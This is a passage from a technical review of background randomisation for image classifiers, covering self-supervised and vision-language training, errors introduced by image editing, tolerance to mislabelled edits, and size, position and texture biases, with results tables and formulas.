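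The gains also carried over to ObjectNet, a hard collection of real photographs taken with deliberately varied backgrounds, viewing angles and object orientations. Accuracy rose from 14.4% to 18.2% for MoCo-v2, from 20.4% to 22.3% for BYOL and from 16.1% to 18.1% for SwAV. Because angle and orientation vary too, these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from ignoring backgrounds.

### Why labelled training gained nothing

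Ryali and colleagues then used the same edits in ordinary labelled training, where accuracy barely changed. The network scored 76.4% without edits, 76.4% to 76.6% with random backgrounds in 10% to 30% of images, and 76.0% with random backgrounds in half of them. Training for 300 passes instead of 90 did not help, and neither did further training on unedited photographs.

Background edits do not help every self-supervised method. RotNet, an older one, rotates each image and trains a network to predict the rotation. It scored 36.1% without the edits and no higher with them.

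Ryali and colleagues suggest from these two results that the edits help most when training compares images, because the background then offers an easy way to decide which images belong together. This seems plausible, since two unedited views of one photograph nearly always share a scene, which makes the scene an almost perfect guide to which views match. The scene is a weaker guide to a class label such as "duck", because the label covers photographs taken in many different places. But RotNet is only one counterexample, and it used a smaller and older network, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

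The result also concerns ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the background usually matches the label, so it doesn't conflict with the large gains on misleading backgrounds seen in labelled training. It also doesn't rule out gains from other versions of the method. Nauen and colleagues later improved labelled ImageNet training with ForAug, which also changes each object's size and position.

### Vision-language encoders and generated backgrounds

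Backgrounds can also help vision-language encoders such as CLIP match pictures to captions. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes links between objects and backgrounds, such as between zebras and grassland, as a dominant source of spurious correlations in these models.

Like BYOL, BAP needs no negatives, because Zaazou and Thomas train the encoder towards its own average output for each object over $K$ random backgrounds. They average because the output for a pasted image is roughly a sum of an object part and a background part:

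$$z \approx v_{\text{object}} + v_{\text{background}}.$$

Averaging keeps the object part and makes the background part nearly the same for every object, so the background no longer helps tell objects apart. Its remaining variation shrinks in proportion to $1/K$.

To test the assumption, Zaazou and Thomas measured how closely the output for a pasted image matched the direction of the sum of the outputs for its two parts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the mid-sized SigLIP 2 encoder scored 0.91, CLIP scored 0.82, and DINOv2, a self-supervised network trained without captions, scored 0.66. They interpreted the high scores as support for the assumption.

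Most of the benefit seems to come from training the encoder to give the same output for a bird on many backgrounds, rather than from averaging the target over backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without exceptions was 87.1% when the target was made from a single random background and 92.1% when it was averaged over 16.

BAP also made the encoder itself less sensitive to backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas measured how far CLIP's average output for a class of birds moved when the background changed from land to water, relative to the normal spread of outputs. This ratio was 30.4 for the original encoder, 9.8 after labelled training on the same pasted images, and 2.2 after BAP.

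The tests of BAP on CounterAnimal's natural photographs are harder to interpret. CounterAnimal separates easy photographs from hard ones by CLIP's accuracy, and *Concept Regions Matter* argues that this is not enough to diagnose sensitivity to backgrounds. A photograph can also be hard because the animal is small or partly hidden, so some of BAP's gain may not come from reduced sensitivity to backgrounds.

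*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* applies the contrastive approach to generated scenes. Its positives are two pictures of the same bird on different backgrounds, and its negatives are pictures of other birds. Because the backgrounds come from four fixed prompts, two for water and two for land, two different pictures of one bird show the same type of scene a third of the time, while pictures of different birds do so about half the time. A shared type of scene is therefore evidence against a match, so ordinary negatives have some of the same effect as negatives matched by type of scene.

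The full method is only partly self-supervised, since it starts from a network trained on ImageNet labels and finishes with Group DRO, which needs group labels. It was also tested on real NICO++ photographs of foxes and wolves, in autumn and dim scenes that the prompts left out. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.4%, against 74.9% for ordinary training, but DFR reached 87.3% without generating any images.

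Later training can undo what a network has learned about ignoring backgrounds. When Zaazou and Thomas continued training the whole encoder on the skewed Waterbirds images after BAP, worst-group accuracy fell sharply, so they recommend freezing the encoder and training only a classifier on top. The generated-scene method trains its early layers at a lower learning rate than its classifier. Using the same learning rate for all layers lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.5% to 85.8%, a larger drop than leaving out the self-supervised stage caused.

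## Errors and new cues introduced by the editing

The argument for background randomisation depends on each edit changing the whole background and nothing else. In practice, the editing program often cuts off part of the object, keeps some of the old background around it, leaves a mark that reveals the label, or fails to change the background at all. Some of these errors matter less than expected, but others can undo most of the benefit even when rare.

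### Masks that are too small or too large

A mask that is too small cuts off part of the object. If a duck loses its bill and feet, the network has to learn "waterbird" from a brown, oval body. The missing parts may also remain in the duck's old background, where the program may later paste a sparrow. A mask that is too large keeps the whole duck along with a rim of the surrounding pond.

Roder and Schweighofer compared these errors on Waterbirds. They used the dataset's exact outlines to label 287 images on a 16 × 16 grid in several ways:

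- Tight labels mark a square as bird only if the bird fills it completely.
- Generous labels mark a square if it contains a single bird pixel.
- Intermediate labels mark a square if the bird covers at least a quarter of it.

They then trained a detector on each set of labels and ran AutoBackSwap with the resulting masks. Generous labels lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly compared with intermediate ones. Tight labels sharply lowered overall accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy even more.

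The size of the squares probably explains much of the damage. On an image 224 pixels wide, each square is 14 pixels wide, and a bill or a leg seldom fills one. The detector therefore learns from tight labels that these parts are background, although they are some of the best evidence of the kind of bird.

More surprisingly, generous masks do little harm. The rim of water around a duck comes from the original photograph, so it matches the label as often as the whole scene did. In the logistic version of Alavi's linear model, a thin rim would therefore have the same salience as a whole lake, and the network could classify birds by the few pixels around their feet. In a new photograph of a duck in a forest, the leaves there would shift the prediction towards "landbird".

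The small loss suggests that real networks do this only to a small extent, perhaps because a rim is harder to learn from than a lake. AutoBackSwap's strict threshold for cutting out the foreground may also have trimmed some of the rim. The test covers one dataset, and the generous labels were at most one square too wide, so it doesn't show that much looser masks would be safe. But an annotator who is unsure about a square should probably mark it.

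Rims of the old background left around an object can also make the measured background gap too small. In Mixed-Rand, such a rim still comes from the object's own class, so it may help the network despite the new scene. Xiao and colleagues reduced this problem by removing bad cut-outs from the test set.

### Holes, outlines and pasted edges

Removing an object leaves a hole, and the shape of the hole can reveal what was there. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of ImageNet-9 images with the object removed, and tested each network on new images of the same kind. Accuracy was 50% when a strip of background covered the rectangle around the object, 54% when that rectangle was black, and 71% when only the object's silhouette was black. The background accounts for part of the accuracy in all three cases, but the silhouette clearly adds a lot.

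Their network trained on random backgrounds shows the effect of the outline more directly, because it had learned almost nothing about scenes. It scored about 15% on images with a black rectangle but 26.7% on images with a black silhouette.

An object's outline is a legitimate cue when the object is present, because shape helps identify it. An outline left by a removed object is misleading in images that are supposed to contain no object, such as the empty scenes that Chang and colleagues label "not $y$". AutoBackSwap is less affected by this problem, because any trace of a removed duck appears behind both ducks and sparrows.

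Pasted edges, too, can become a shortcut only if they are more common with one label than with another, which can easily happen when some photographs stay unedited. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and the program cuts out 90% of the waterbirds but only 60% of the landbirds, because landbirds often sit behind twigs. Landbirds then make up 80% of the images without pasted edges. The photographs the network classifies after training also lack pasted edges, so it may lean towards "landbird" on all of them. Editing the same share of each class avoids this.

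Pasting can also make training images worse without creating a shortcut. Training on Mixed-Same is a way to measure this effect, because its images have the same pasting damage but backgrounds from the object's own class. The table gives results from Xiao and colleagues for networks trained on three versions of ImageNet-9.

| Training images | Accuracy on Original | Accuracy on Mixed-Same | Accuracy on Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
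|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 23.0 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | −0.2 |

Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 12.8 points. The table suggests that about 11 of these points came from cutting and pasting, and only about 2 from making the background uninformative. The training set still contained GrabCut's bad cut-outs, so better masks should make the drop considerably smaller.

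Familiarity with pasted edges, which could give a network an unfair advantage in tests that use pasted images, explains little, if any, of the benefit of random backgrounds in this test. The Mixed-Same network was trained on just as many pasted edges as the Mixed-Rand network, yet it did slightly worse on the Mixed-Rand test than the network trained on ordinary photographs.

Hiding the edges also seems to matter little, judging by the tiny gain that Nauen and colleagues got from blurring them.

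### Unwanted objects in the new background

A supposedly empty background can still contain an object. If a photograph shows two dogs but the annotator drew a rectangle around only one, the other remains after the program removes the first. Xiao and colleagues found such cases in ImageNet-9 and removed them from the test set by hand. In training, a leftover dog could end up behind a fish in an image labelled "fish".

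Image generators can cause the same problem because they may add unrequested objects, especially in complex scenes. Schwalbe and colleagues name this as a limitation of generated backgrounds. They filtered out backgrounds in which a classifier recognised the object's class, and they also left out crowded scenes because one of their object classes was "person".

Filtering backgrounds with a classifier can reintroduce a spurious correlation, because a classifier that relies on backgrounds may predict "duck" for an empty pond. The filter would then reject ponds as backgrounds for ducks but allow them for sparrows, making a pond evidence against "duck". A detector that has to locate the object would be a safer filter, since it is less likely to detect a duck in an empty pond. Applying the same filter regardless of the object being added would also keep the choice of background independent of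 the label.

### Generated edits that change too much or too little

Image editors that follow written instructions can fail by changing the object or by leaving the background as it was. Alavi measured both failures on 200 Waterbirds images. For each edit, a vision-language model judged whether the bird was unchanged and whether the editor had followed the instruction. Alavi then used detectors and exact bird outlines to determine what had actually changed.

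| Editor | Edits that passed the check | Bird altered, among those that passed | Background changed as intended, among those that passed | Usable share of all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix, which redraws the whole image | 40.0% | 63.7% | 30.0% | 6.0% |
| InstructPix2Pix, with the original bird pasted back | 84.0% | 0% | 35.1% | 29.5% |
| Stable Diffusion, repainting only outside the bird | 88.0% | 0% | 53.4% | 47.0% |

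When the bird was not protected, the first editor redrew it in 79% of all edits, and the checking model missed many of these cases. Restoring the bird's original pixels, or leaving them unedited, solved this problem. But about half of the best editor's edits that passed the check still had the wrong kind of background, because the checking model too readily marked the instruction as followed.

In the main experiment, a program also wrote the instructions, based on how images that were hard for a classifier differed from easy ones. The edits almost never damaged the object, with one case among 2,094 accepted edits on Waterbirds. However, only 14–43% of accepted edits across three datasets changed the true background type (17–25% on Waterbirds). These percentages somewhat understate the editor's ability, since some instructions were for other changes, such as adding a sailboat.

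Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.1% with ordinary training, 80.0% with generated edits and 93.5% with exact background swaps. A rough calculation shows why weak edits leave so much of the shortcut in place. If edits switch the background between land and water in a share $f$ of the training images, the background agrees with the label at a rate of

$$0.95(1-f) + 0.05f = 0.95 - 0.9f.$$

Full randomisation switches the background in half of the images, which lowers the share whose background matches the label to 50%. Switching a fifth of them leaves that share at 77%, so the background still predicts the label fairly well.

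Generated edits may still be worth using when exact ones are unavailable. On the hard versions of Spawrious, they raised Alavi's worst-group accuracy from 55.1% to 73.2% in the one-to-one setting and from 34.1% to 46.5% in the many-to-many setting.

The edits made results worse in a test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the shortcut. In one run, the program ended up adding or removing beards and sports-stadium backgrounds. Retraining the classifier's last layer on the edited portraits gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.0%, compared with 43.5% when it was retrained on unedited ones. Alavi suspects that the beard edits also altered the hair, but no separate test confirmed this.

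CLIP was also poor at checking edits. Alavi trained a network to generate edits that changed a classifier's predictions, and used CLIP to reject those that had destroyed the object. CLIP accepted 92% of the edits that altered the bird, and 79% of those that altered the animal in pictures of cats and dogs. Some of the cat and dog edits covered 70–99% of the picture with stripes and a green texture, yet CLIP gave the original label a probability of 53–60%, just above the 50% needed to pass. With only two labels to choose from, even a meaningless pattern can get a probability of about 50%.

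These rates are probably higher than an ordinary editor would produce, because the network was rewarded for edits that CLIP accepted. But CLIP also relies on backgrounds itself, which would be a problem with any editor. It may reject a good picture of a duck in a forest and accept one of a duck on a lake. The accepted images would then keep some of the link between water and waterbirds that the edits were meant to remove.

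### How many false accepts training can tolerate

The linear model gives an exact limit on how many false accepts (edits that change the object but keep the old label) a classifier can tolerate. Suppose the object points to the right label with probability $p$, and the edit replaces it with an object of the other class in a share $\delta$ of the training images. The object then agrees with the label at a rate of

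$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta = p - \delta(2p-1).$$

As before, the classifier gets even the hardest images right if the object's salience is greater than the summed salience of the uncovered shortcuts, $R = \sum_j \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$:

$$\log\frac{p_\delta}{1-p_\delta} > R.$$

The logistic function, $\sigma(R) = 1/(1+e^{-R})$, turns a salience back into a probability, so the condition is the same as $p_\delta > \sigma(R)$. Substituting for $p_\delta$ and solving for $\delta$ gives Alavi's tolerance:

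$$\delta < \delta^* = \frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}.$$

The table shows the tolerance when the object is right 95% of the time.

| Uncovered shortcuts | $R$ | $\sigma(R)$ | Tolerance $\delta^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| One that agrees with the label 80% of the time | 1.39 | 0.80 | 17% |
| One that agrees 90% of the time | 2.20 | 0.90 | 5.6% |
| Two that each agree 80% of the time | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.0% |

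If no other shortcut is available, the classifier can still learn to use the object when almost half of the edits are bad, because the object only has to match the label more often than not. Any shortcut that the randomisation doesn't cover gives the classifier an alternative to the object, and wrongly accepting bad edits makes the classifier more likely to rely on that shortcut.

Alavi checked the formula in simulations with five shortcuts. With two, three and four shortcuts covered, the formula predicted tolerances of 7.7%, 24.3% and 39.0%, and the highest rates that left every group correct were 7%, 24% and 38%. When the program edited only half of the training images, the tolerance was much lower, falling from 24% to 6% with three shortcuts covered, because the covered shortcuts kept some of their influence.

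### Birds with two shortcuts and unequal classes

Alavi then added false accepts to a version of Waterbirds in which both the background and a watermark predict the label. In each false accept, the program pasted in a bird of the other class and kept the old label.

With only the backgrounds randomised, 5% false accepts cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The network had largely stopped using the bird. On test pictures with the bird swapped, its predictions matched the new bird only 18% of the time, compared with 90% without the false accepts.

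This was worse than the formula had predicted. The watermark agrees with the label 90% of the time, and if the bird always gives the right answer, the tolerance should be $1 - 0.9 = 10\%$. But the formula assumes equally common classes, and only 21% of the training images are labelled "waterbird". A classifier trained on them favours "landbird" from the start, by $\log(0.79/0.21) = 1.32$ on the salience scale. A waterbird has to overcome this preference as well as a misleading watermark. If $\pi$ is the share of one class, the tolerance becomes

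$$\delta^*_\pi = \frac{p-\sigma\left(R+\left|\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right|\right)}{2p-1}.$$

For these birds, this gives 3% with only the background covered and 21% with both shortcuts covered, instead of 10% and 50%.

The 21% comes from the class balance. Of 100 training images, 21 have the label "waterbird" and 79 have the label "landbird". If 21% of each group shows the wrong bird, about 17 waterbirds have the right label and about 17 have the label "landbird", so a picture of a waterbird is about equally likely to have either label. At higher rates, "landbird" is the better guess for every picture, and Alavi's network did predict the majority class for every image once 20% of the edits were bad.

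The corrected tolerances match the points where accuracy broke down, but Alavi worked out the correction after seeing the first prediction fail, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Deep networks may also decline more gradually than the linear model. In the experiment with cats, dogs and four artificial marks, with all four marks covered, 30% false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.3% to 54.7%, without a sudden collapse.

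### Auditing a sample of edits

The simplest safeguard is to look at some of the edited images. Alavi's procedure is to check 50 accepted edits of each type and calculate an upper limit on the false-accept rate with 95% confidence. If none of the 50 are bad, the limit is 5.8%, since a rate of 5.8% would produce 50 good edits in a row only 5% of the time. Any type of edit with a limit above 15% is dropped, which means four or more bad edits out of 50.

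In the two-shortcut bird experiment, one of the candidate edits swapped the bird itself. The audit removed this edit because all 50 of its accepted images were bad. Worst-group accuracy reached 98.2% with the audit, compared with 85.6% without it.

An audit of this size catches disastrous edits but can easily miss harmful ones. A type of edit with a 5% false-accept rate would pass about three times out of four, yet a 5% rate was enough to cause a 30-point drop when the watermark was uncovered. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3% would require checking about 99 edits and finding no errors. Showing that it is below 1% would require about 299.

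Alavi's audits used known answers or other models to check the edits, never people. For generated edits, the models flagged only 43–56% of the images in which InstructPix2Pix had redrawn the object. The rest may not all be misses, since some redrawn objects could still have matched their labels, but a person looking at a hundred images would give a more trustworthy answer.

The audit should also record whether the background changed. In the Waterbirds experiment with generated edits, most edits left the background type unchanged, but an audit that checked only for damage to the birds would have found almost nothing wrong.

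### Training that limits the damage

Some false accepts will get through any audit, and their effect depends on how closely the network fits them. In the noise-free version of the linear model, where the object and all uncovered shortcuts always agree with the label in training, a single false accept can ruin the classifier. In one of Alavi's simulations with 1,000 examples, worst-group accuracy fell to zero after 873 training steps, as soon as the classifier had fitted the one false accept.

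Suppose the watermark is uncovered and always matches the label. A false accept might show a sparrow with the waterbirds' watermark and the label "waterbird". The hardest test image for landbirds also shows a sparrow with the waterbirds' watermark, but its correct label is "landbird". A classifier that ignores the background can't match both labels, so if it fits the false accept, it gets the test image wrong. The result depends on the watermark matching the label in every training image. One correctly labelled sparrow with the waterbirds' watermark would restore some weight to the bird.

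Regularisation discourages the classifier from fitting rare examples like this. A common form adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so the classifier increases its weights only if this improves its predictions enough to outweigh the increase in the penalty. In the same simulation, Alavi found that penalties of 0.001 or less did not allow even one false accept. A penalty of 0.01 allowed up to five per 1,000 examples, and a penalty of 0.1 allowed up to 30.

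The bird experiment supports the same conclusion. With only the background covered and 5% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 63.4% with regularised training and 47.2% when the network was trained until it fitted its training images almost perfectly. With both shortcuts covered, the closer fit did no extra harm.

The penalty for predicting differently on the original and edited versions of an image can lower accuracy when some edits are wrong. It helped slightly on Waterbirds when the edits were exact. But if an edit replaces a duck with a sparrow, the penalty trains the network to give both the same answer, and so to ignore the bird. With both shortcuts covered and 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

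## Cues that stay with the object: size, position, texture and colour

Even with perfect masks, background randomisation leaves some shortcuts in place. The program copies the object's pixels into a new scene and keeps the label, so each feature of the object predicts the label exactly as well as before. If most waterbirds in the training set are white, most of the pasted ones will be too, and a network can still learn to predict "waterbird" from the bird's colour, which is an uncovered shortcut in Alavi's terms.

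The same applies to an object's size and position if the program pastes the object back at the same scale and in the same place. Texture and colour are harder to vary because they are in the pixels that the program has to copy.

### How size and position affect reliance on the background

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the picture and fill much of the frame with it. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured this in ImageNet using the rectangles that annotators had drawn around objects. On average, a rectangle covered about half of the image. Among the classes, toyshops are the largest and most central objects, balance beams are the smallest, and volleyballs are the furthest from the centre. Size and position can therefore help predict the label, although neither defines the class.

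Size and position also change how much the background matters. Fatima and colleagues cut out the rectangle around each object in ImageNet's validation images and filled in the hole. They then shrank the rectangle to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide and pasted it onto a background 224 pixels wide, covering 6%, 14% or 25% of the picture. They placed the square in the centre or the top right corner, on either the object's own filled-in background or a random one. The table gives accuracies for two networks trained on ordinary photographs. On unedited images, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scored 85.9% and the ResNet-50 scored 80.2%.

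| Network | Object width | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 112 pixels | 79.8 | 67.4 | 76.5 | 60.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 84 pixels | 74.4 | 50.8 | 70.1 | 46.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 56 pixels | 59.6 | 20.2 | 50.1 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 112 pixels | 72.4 | 55.9 | 70.2 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 84 pixels | 62.2 | 23.4 | 56.8 | 24.2 |
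| ResNet-50 | 56 pixels | 45.8 | 11.8 | 36.7 | 6.8 |

The background matters much more when the object is small. With the object in the centre, a random background lowered ConvNeXt's score by 12 points when the object was 112 pixels wide and by 39 points when it was 56 pixels wide. Small objects are harder to recognise on any background, but each drop was measured at a fixed size, with only the background changed. A small object shows less detail and leaves more of the background visible, so it makes sense that the network relies more on the background.

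The evidence on position is weaker. Fatima and colleagues conclude that networks rely most on the background when the object is small and far from the centre. Moving an object to the corner lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by 3 to 10 points, but it did so on both kinds of background. For the smallest objects, a random background lowered accuracy slightly less in the corner (35 points) than in the centre (39 points).

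Position mattered more in a harder version of the test, which put nine dog breeds and a box turtle on especially misleading scenes, such as those of volleyballs and gondolas. With objects 112 pixels wide, moving the animal from the centre to the corner lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy from 45.4% to 17.0% on the misleading scenes, but only from 83.2% to 79.8% on the animal's own background. The ResNet-50 lost much less accuracy, and another network, CoAtNet, did slightly better in the corner. So the effect of position seems to vary a lot between networks.

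These tests may understate how much the background matters, because each pasted square also contains some of the object's old surroundings. When Fatima and colleagues cut the object out along its outline and pasted only that, ConvNeXt's accuracy on centred objects 112 pixels wide fell by 12 points on their own backgrounds and by 25 on random ones. The researchers attribute this to masks that are inaccurate for small, thin objects such as insects. That would explain a drop on both kinds of background, but the larger drop on random ones suggests that the old surroundings had also been helping.

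### Training on small and off-centre objects

General augmentation does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Fatima and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained without any augmentation with one trained using random image edits, erased patches and blended images. The augmented network was 4 points more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. But on random backgrounds with a 112-pixel object in the corner, its accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 46.6% for the unaugmented network. It was more accurate than the unaugmented network when the objects were on their own backgrounds, so switching to random backgrounds lowered its accuracy by 32 points, compared with 18 for the unaugmented network.

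Training on the difficult combinations works much better. Fatima and colleagues took the ResNet-50 from the table and trained it further on equal numbers of images from all twelve combinations of size, position and background. For the smallest objects in the corner, accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 6.8% to 54.5%. Accuracy on the objects' own backgrounds was 60.8% after this training, so the random background reduced accuracy by 6 points instead of 30. The test images came from the same editing process as the training images, which may have inflated the gains.

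The network got most of this benefit without a balanced training set. In another experiment, only a fifth of the training images came from the eight harder combinations. Ordinary training on this set raised average accuracy on the four hardest combinations from 16.5% to 57.6%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data with DFR gave only slightly more, 59.8%.

### What ForAug changes

ForAug, the method that Nauen and colleagues applied to the whole of ImageNet, was designed to deal with all three cues. It has a separate setting for each:

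- **Background:** drawing from the backgrounds of all classes makes the scene independent of the label.
- **Position:** placing the object anywhere with equal probability makes its position independent of the label.
- **Size:** drawing the size from a range weakens the link between size and label, but does not remove it.

The size setting is only a partial fix because the range depends partly on the object's original size. Suppose ducks usually fill 10% of their photographs and elephants 60%, while the objects removed from the backgrounds filled 30% on average. If the program used the average of the two sizes, ducks would fill about 20% of the new pictures and elephants about 45%. The difference between the classes would be halved, but a network could still use it. ForAug draws from a wide range around these sizes, which makes size a less reliable cue for any single picture, but elephants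 will still tend to be bigger. Drawing every object's size from the same range would completely remove the link between size and class, though some objects might then become too small to recognise.

Nauen and colleagues trained ten networks on ImageNet with and without ForAug. ViT, DeiT and Swin are vision transformers. DeiT has the same structure as ViT but uses stronger general augmentation in training. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

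| Network | Without ForAug | With ForAug | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, small | 79.1 | 81.4 | +2.3 |
| ViT, base | 77.6 | 81.1 | +3.5 |
| ViT, large | 75.3 | 79.8 | +4.5 |
| DeiT, small | 80.1 | 80.0 | −0.1 |
| DeiT, base | 81.9 | 81.9 | 0.0 |
| DeiT, large | 79.3 | 82.4 | +3.1 |
| Swin, tiny | 77.9 | 79.7 | +1.8 |
| Swin, small | 79.4 | 80.6 | +1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.3 | 78.8 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.4 | 80.4 | +1.0 |

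With only basic augmentation, the base ViT gained 6 points. The method also helped when Nauen and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on other datasets without using ForAug again. For example, the base ViT's accuracy at identifying aircraft models rose from 71.7% to 79.0%.

These gains probably come largely from the greater variety of training images. Without ForAug, the large ViT did worse than the small one, a sign of overfitting, and it gained the most when ForAug was added. The gains are not good evidence that the networks stopped using shortcuts, since the usual background, size and position still help on ordinary photographs.

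### Measuring the three biases

Nauen and colleagues measured background bias by dividing a network's accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from any class by its accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class. A network that ignores the type of background would score 1. Seven networks scored between 0.70 and 0.79 with ordinary training, and all scored 0.99 or 1.00 with ForAug.

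For centre bias, they divided the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and measured accuracy with the object in each cell. If $A_{\text{corner}}$ is the lowest accuracy in any corner cell, $A_{\text{side}}$ the lowest in any cell along the middle of a side, and $A_{\text{centre}}$ the accuracy in the central cell, then

$$\text{centre bias} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{corner}} + A_{\text{side}}}{2A_{\text{centre}}}.$$

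A network that is 80% accurate in the centre, 60% in its worst corner and 70% in its worst side cell would have a centre bias of about 0.19. Training with ForAug reduced this bias in all the networks tested. To measure size bias, Nauen and colleagues enlarged or shrank the objects and compared the networks' accuracy with their accuracy at the usual size. Networks trained with ForAug lost accuracy more slowly as the objects shrank.

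ForAug changed all three cues together, so most of these results don't show the separate effect of each setting. A smaller experiment on TinyImageNet isolates position. The table shows a small ViT's accuracy on pasted objects that were mostly near the centre or mostly near the edges.

| Training | Objects near the centre | Objects near the edges |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.1 | 60.5 |
| ForAug, objects mostly near the centre | 79.7 | 77.2 |
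| ForAug, objects anywhere | 80.4 | 79.5 |
| ForAug, objects mostly near the edges | 79.1 | 79.3 |

When the pasted objects stayed near the centre in training, accuracy rose a lot, but the preference for central objects remained at about 2.5 points. Placing objects anywhere in the image reduced this preference to 0.9 points. The differences are small, but they fit the argument that a network keeps using a cue that the augmentation doesn't vary.

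Nauen and colleagues also tested their networks on the images from *Corner Cases*, and the results suggest that the background scores of nearly 1.00 are too optimistic. The next table shows how many points the small ViT lost when an object in the corner had a random background instead of its own.

| Object width | Loss without ForAug | Loss with ForAug |
|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 15.8 | 10.0 |
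| 84 pixels | 22.1 | 16.8 |
| 56 pixels | 22.2 | 22.3 |

ForAug improved accuracy in all of these cases, including from 6.4% to 17.6% for the smallest objects on random backgrounds, but the background clearly still mattered. Different baselines may explain part of the difference between the two tests. *Corner Cases* compares a random background with the object's own, whereas the background score compares it with other backgrounds from the same class. An object's own background may contain traces of the object, and it also matches the surroundings inside the pasted square. ForAug also mixes in unedited photographs, which keep some of the original link between background and label.

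### When the object alone is harder to recognise

Removing background, size and position cues entirely does not always close the gap between easy and hard photographs. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CounterAnimal, which shows animals in typical and untypical surroundings. A program cut out each animal, put it on plain grey, then cropped and enlarged the picture so that every animal was central and large. CLIP models then classified the pictures without further training.

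Two of the models were about 10 and 6 points less accurate on the animals from untypical surroundings, and removing the backgrounds barely changed these gaps. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds can't be the only cause. The cropping makes differences in size and position an unlikely explanation, although enlarging a distant animal doesn't restore detail the camera missed. The rest of the gap may come from poses, lighting, partly hidden animals or unusual colours, none of which a new background would change.

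### Texture bias and its measurement

Texture is the fine, repeated pattern on a surface, such as fur or bark. Texture bias is a tendency to classify objects by texture rather than shape when the two point to different classes. Geirhos and colleagues made the idea well known in 2019 with pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) recounts that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet more often chose the texture's class, while people more often chose the shape's.

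In 2021, Ryali and colleagues used this test to see whether background edits change texture bias. The table shows their networks' shape bias, the percentage of decisions that follow shape. A network trained with labels and no background edits scored 22.1%.

| Method | Ordinary views | Grey backgrounds | Random or matched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 (matched) | 28.8 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| BYOL (random) | 27.6 | 29.8 | 31.0 |
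| SwAV (random) | 17.0 | 17.7 | 19.4 |

Shape bias rose in every case, but only by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Even the network with the highest score followed shape in only a third of its decisions. The same networks became 3 to 6 points more accurate on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Ryali and colleagues suggest that greater use of shape may explain part of this gain, though these pictures often have unusual backgrounds too.

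The networks' shape bias may have increased only because they learned to ignore backgrounds. In the standard test images, the misleading texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that ignores the background would be less influenced by that texture. Its shape-bias score would rise even if it relied on the object's own texture as much as before.

Two later experiments show how large this effect can be. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually faded the background texture to white, and shape bias rose steadily in all the networks tested. Once the background texture was completely gone, a ResNet-50 trained with labels ended with only a slight bias towards shape, while a self-supervised one reached nearly 100%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also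 found that removing the background texture raised shape-bias scores, although the shapes were unchanged. To test whether background randomisation affects how models use an object's texture, researchers would have to repeat the test with texture only on the object.

### Do networks depend on texture?

Researchers also disagree about how much ordinary recognition depends on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead of making two kinds conflict. They reduced texture by blurring fine detail while keeping edges, and destroyed local shape by cutting images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% with shuffled pieces. With shuffled pieces, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with modern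 methods kept 62%.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. That may be right, but the blurring used to remove texture was weaker than the shuffling used to remove shape. In a separate check with nearly the same settings, blurring left about half of the texture by the study's own measure, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have lowered accuracy much more, although it would also have damaged the shapes.

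The older finding still holds when shape and texture conflict. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reported that standard vision networks mostly followed texture on such pictures, for example a car with the texture of a keyboard. Training with language guidance moved them towards shape. The two results are compatible because a network can prefer texture when the cues conflict and still recognise most ordinary objects without it.

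### Why a mask cannot pick out the core features

It is also not obvious that a network should ignore texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim et al., 2026) lists strawberries and cheetahs among the classes for which texture is central to recognition, and hourglasses among those for which shape is. A cheetah's spots are a core feature, or at least part of one. White feathers are a core feature for separating snow geese from greylag geese, but a spurious one for separating waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds in the training set happen to be white.

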